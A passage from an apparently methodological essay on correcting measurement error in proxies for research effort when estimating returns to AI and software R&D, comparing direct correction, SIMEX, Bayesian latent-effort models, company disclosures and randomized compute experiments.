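| Standard error of the uncorrected λ | Typical error without correction | Typical error with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.079 (published) | 0.19 | 0.14 |
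| 0.145 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The correction helps at the published precision. If the standard error is 0.25 instead, the uncorrected estimate is still too low on average, but it's usually closer to the truth than the corrected one.

If $m$ is known exactly, the correction reduces the typical error when

$$\frac{\hat\lambda}{s} > \sqrt{\frac{1+m}{1-m}}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the uncorrected estimate. (Strictly, $\hat\lambda$ here is the average estimate over many samples.) For $m = 0.7$, the uncorrected estimate has to be at least 2.4 standard errors from zero. The Stockfish estimate is 5.0 standard errors from zero, so it passes easily. The US estimate is only 1.6, and an $m$ of 0.61 would require 2.0, so correcting it would probably increase the error in $\lambda$.

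Simulations by Nab and Groenwold show the same trade-off. With 125 observations and a reliability of 0.625, the correction raised the mean squared error from 0.015 to 0.026. But the corrected confidence intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time at every sample size, while the uncorrected intervals contained it between 45 and 91 percent of the time. An analyst with a small sample may therefore prefer to use the uncorrected estimate as a best guess and the corrected interval to express uncertainty.

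Correcting the Stockfish estimate of $r$ is worthwhile if $m$ is about 0.7. The corrected estimate is 1.03, with a standard error of about 0.18 that comes mostly from sampling error in the original estimate. If the true value is 1.03, the published estimate of 0.83 has a larger typical error, about 0.25. Neither estimate is accurate enough to determine whether $r$ is above 1.

A reliability estimated from a small sample can also be close to zero by chance, and dividing by it then gives an enormous number. *Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses*, a paper on statistical methods in genetics, reports this kind of instability and recommends a simulation method instead.

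### Simulation-extrapolation

That method is simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), which Cook and Stefanski introduced in 1994. It makes the proxy noisier on purpose, measures how the estimates change, and projects the pattern back to a proxy with no noise. The analyst still needs the error variance, $\text{var}(u)$. Nab and Groenwold describe a typical version:

1. Add random noise to the proxy with a variance of $\tau\,\text{var}(u)$, starting with $\tau = 0.5$.
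2. Run the regression again and record the coefficients.
3. Repeat the first two steps 100 times and average the results.
4. Do the same for $\tau = 1$, 1.5 and 2.
5. Fit a curve to the averages and extend it to $\tau = -1$.

The total error variance is $(1+\tau)\,\text{var}(u)$, so it would be zero at $\tau = -1$. The table shows what large samples would give in the invented example above, where the true $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the true $\beta$ is 0.4.

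| Added noise τ | Estimated λ | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the original data) | 0.250 | 0.275 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
| 1.5 | 0.143 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.213 |
| −1, from a quadratic curve | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| −1, from the exact curve | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A quadratic curve raises the estimate of $r$ from 0.91 to 1.11. The true value is 1.25, so this removes only about half of the bias. The exact curve is $0.5/(2+\tau)$, which rises more steeply to the left than a quadratic. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) stresses that SIMEX depends on choosing the right curve. Across Nab and Groenwold's simulations, SIMEX had a median bias of −19 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for the direct correction.

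For an ordinary regression, the direct correction is therefore better unless the reliability is very uncertain. SIMEX is more useful for models that have no simple formula for the bias, such as the maximum-likelihood model that Erdil and colleagues fitted to Stockfish. An analyst could add noise to the test counts and refit the model 400 times, only four times as many fits as in the published bootstrap. Since every refit gives new values for both exponents, this also avoids the mistake of correcting $\lambda$ alone.

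The added noise has to last as long as the real errors do. Independent daily noise would mostly cancel between efficiency readings, so the errors in the test counts would seem to cause little bias. Errors in the Elo ratings would also complicate the procedure, because there has been little work on SIMEX with errors in several variables.

### A Bayesian model with unknown effort

A Bayesian model can treat true effort as an unknown. The analyst specifies an equation for how effort drives software progress, an equation for how the proxy differs from effort, and prior distributions for everything unobserved. The model then gives a joint posterior distribution for the exponents, the size of the errors and true effort in each year.

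This would be a natural extension of the four estimates that Erdil and colleagues based on a single observed rate of progress. Their priors for $\lambda$ and $\beta$ were half-Cauchy distributions, which allow only positive values, have a median of 1 and leave a substantial probability of very large values. The extended calculation would no longer treat the author counts as exact, and it would have four steps:

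1. Draw $\lambda$, $\beta$ and the size of the random shocks to progress from their priors.
2. Draw a possible error in the author counts, including an error in their trend, and calculate the path of true effort that it implies.
3. Calculate how probable the observed software progress would be with that path and those exponents.
4. Repeat this many times, giving more weight to the draws that make the observed progress more probable.

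The original model also sets its prior expectation for the initial pace of progress at $r$ times the growth rate of effort. The extended version should use the true growth rate drawn in step 2. Erdil and colleagues warn that when progress is much slower than this expectation, their update tends to lower the estimate of $r$ to account for part of the shortfall. An author count that grew faster than true effort would therefore make $r$ look too low.

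In computer vision, the published median of $r$ is 1.44, with a 90 percent interval from 0.82 to 2.42. Suppose the analyst is 90 percent sure that the number of authors grew between two-thirds and one and a half times as fast as true effort. If $\log r$ and the logarithm of the ratio of these growth rates are both roughly normal, the interval widens to about 0.73–2.83, and the probability that $r$ is below 1 rises from 14 to 19 percent. The median does not change, because the assumed error is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate.

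Random errors in the first and last author counts would add little uncertainty. Even for linear programming, where the count grew least, independent 20 percent errors in both counts would widen the published interval of 0.25–3.10 only to about 0.23–3.2.

With a longer record, the same model could combine headcounts, papers and compute, each with its own errors and its own trend. It could also allow for persistent errors and for mistakes in $A$. This flexibility requires strong assumptions. Sherlock and colleagues note that Bayesian methods need a complete distribution for the measurement error.

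The data may provide little evidence about whether those assumptions are right. With one proxy and normally distributed effort and errors, even a very long Stockfish record would not distinguish between values of $r$ in the earlier range of 0.83 to 2.3, so the estimate within that range would depend on the prior. Erdil and colleagues advise against narrow priors unless the analyst has good independent reasons for them. A validation sample would be one such reason.

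### Better records of research effort

AI companies already have much of the information that outsiders try to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list public disclosures that they think companies could feasibly make. Several of these disclosures would address known errors in the existing proxies.

| Requested disclosure | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| Staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | Total headcount may not follow research staff |
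| Spending on experimental compute, by research area and over time | Outsiders mostly see final training runs |
| Spending on compute for running AI systems in R&D | Headcounts leave out AI labour |
| Total yearly R&D spending, with a price index | Compute prices fall while wages don't |
| Training compute for models released since 2024 | Recent software growth is uncertain |

The split of spending would also give the weights for combining staff and compute. If companies minimise costs, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. Cunningham and colleagues add that even if companies don't minimise costs exactly, the shares still show what the companies believe each input contributes.

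Even two accurate figures for research staff would improve a growth ratio. If a company reported these figures four years apart, with independent errors of 5 percent in each, the typical error in annual growth would be about 0.02. That is 2 percent of a growth rate of 0.85, while the mix of staff in a total headcount could easily cause an error of 14 percent. Estimating $\lambda$ would take a longer series with real departures from the trend. Several years of reported figures could also serve as a validation sample for older headcounts.

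### Experiments that assign the input

Experiments in which the experimenter assigns the research inputs would avoid most of the measurement problem. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly allocating compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much software innovation the researchers achieve.

The experimenter can also make the input vary far more than it usually does. If equal numbers of teams receive 1, 4 and 16 units of compute, log compute has a variance of about 1.28. A typical recording error of 10 percent would add only 0.01 to the measured variance, so the reliability would be about 0.99. If the variation in log progress due to luck has a standard deviation of 1, about 78 teams would be enough to estimate the elasticity with a standard error of 0.1. With budgets of only 1 and 2 units, the same precision would require more than 800 teams.

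Teams may not use exactly the compute they are assigned. Sherlock and colleagues describe the resulting Berkson error as typical of controlled experiments. It doesn't bias the slope if it is unrelated to the size of the budget. But if teams with four times the budget use only three times as much compute, the slope on assigned compute is 79 percent of the true elasticity. The experimenter can correct this by using the assigned budget as an instrument for measured use.

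The elasticity from such a trial measures how one team's progress responds to compute while its staff stays the same, whereas the $\lambda$ of the Jones law describes how progress responds to a proportional increase in all research inputs. The trial could also miss duplication between teams, which would lower $\lambda$ for the whole field. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing ideas at the scale of the largest models would take enough compute for a full training run, so few organisations could do it.

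Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising both labour and experimental compute, but they expect this to be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of human labour. Experimenters could record the amount of AI labour almost exactly, but the results would apply to human researchers only if human and AI labour contribute in similar ways.

One easy way to estimate $\lambda$ is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the compute, or both. If a manager expects 38 percent faster progress from doubling both, the implied $\lambda$ is $\log_2 1.38$, or about 0.46. Because the question fixes the change in input exactly, random errors in the answers would not bias the average of many such estimates toward zero. Systematic optimism among managers would still bias it upward.
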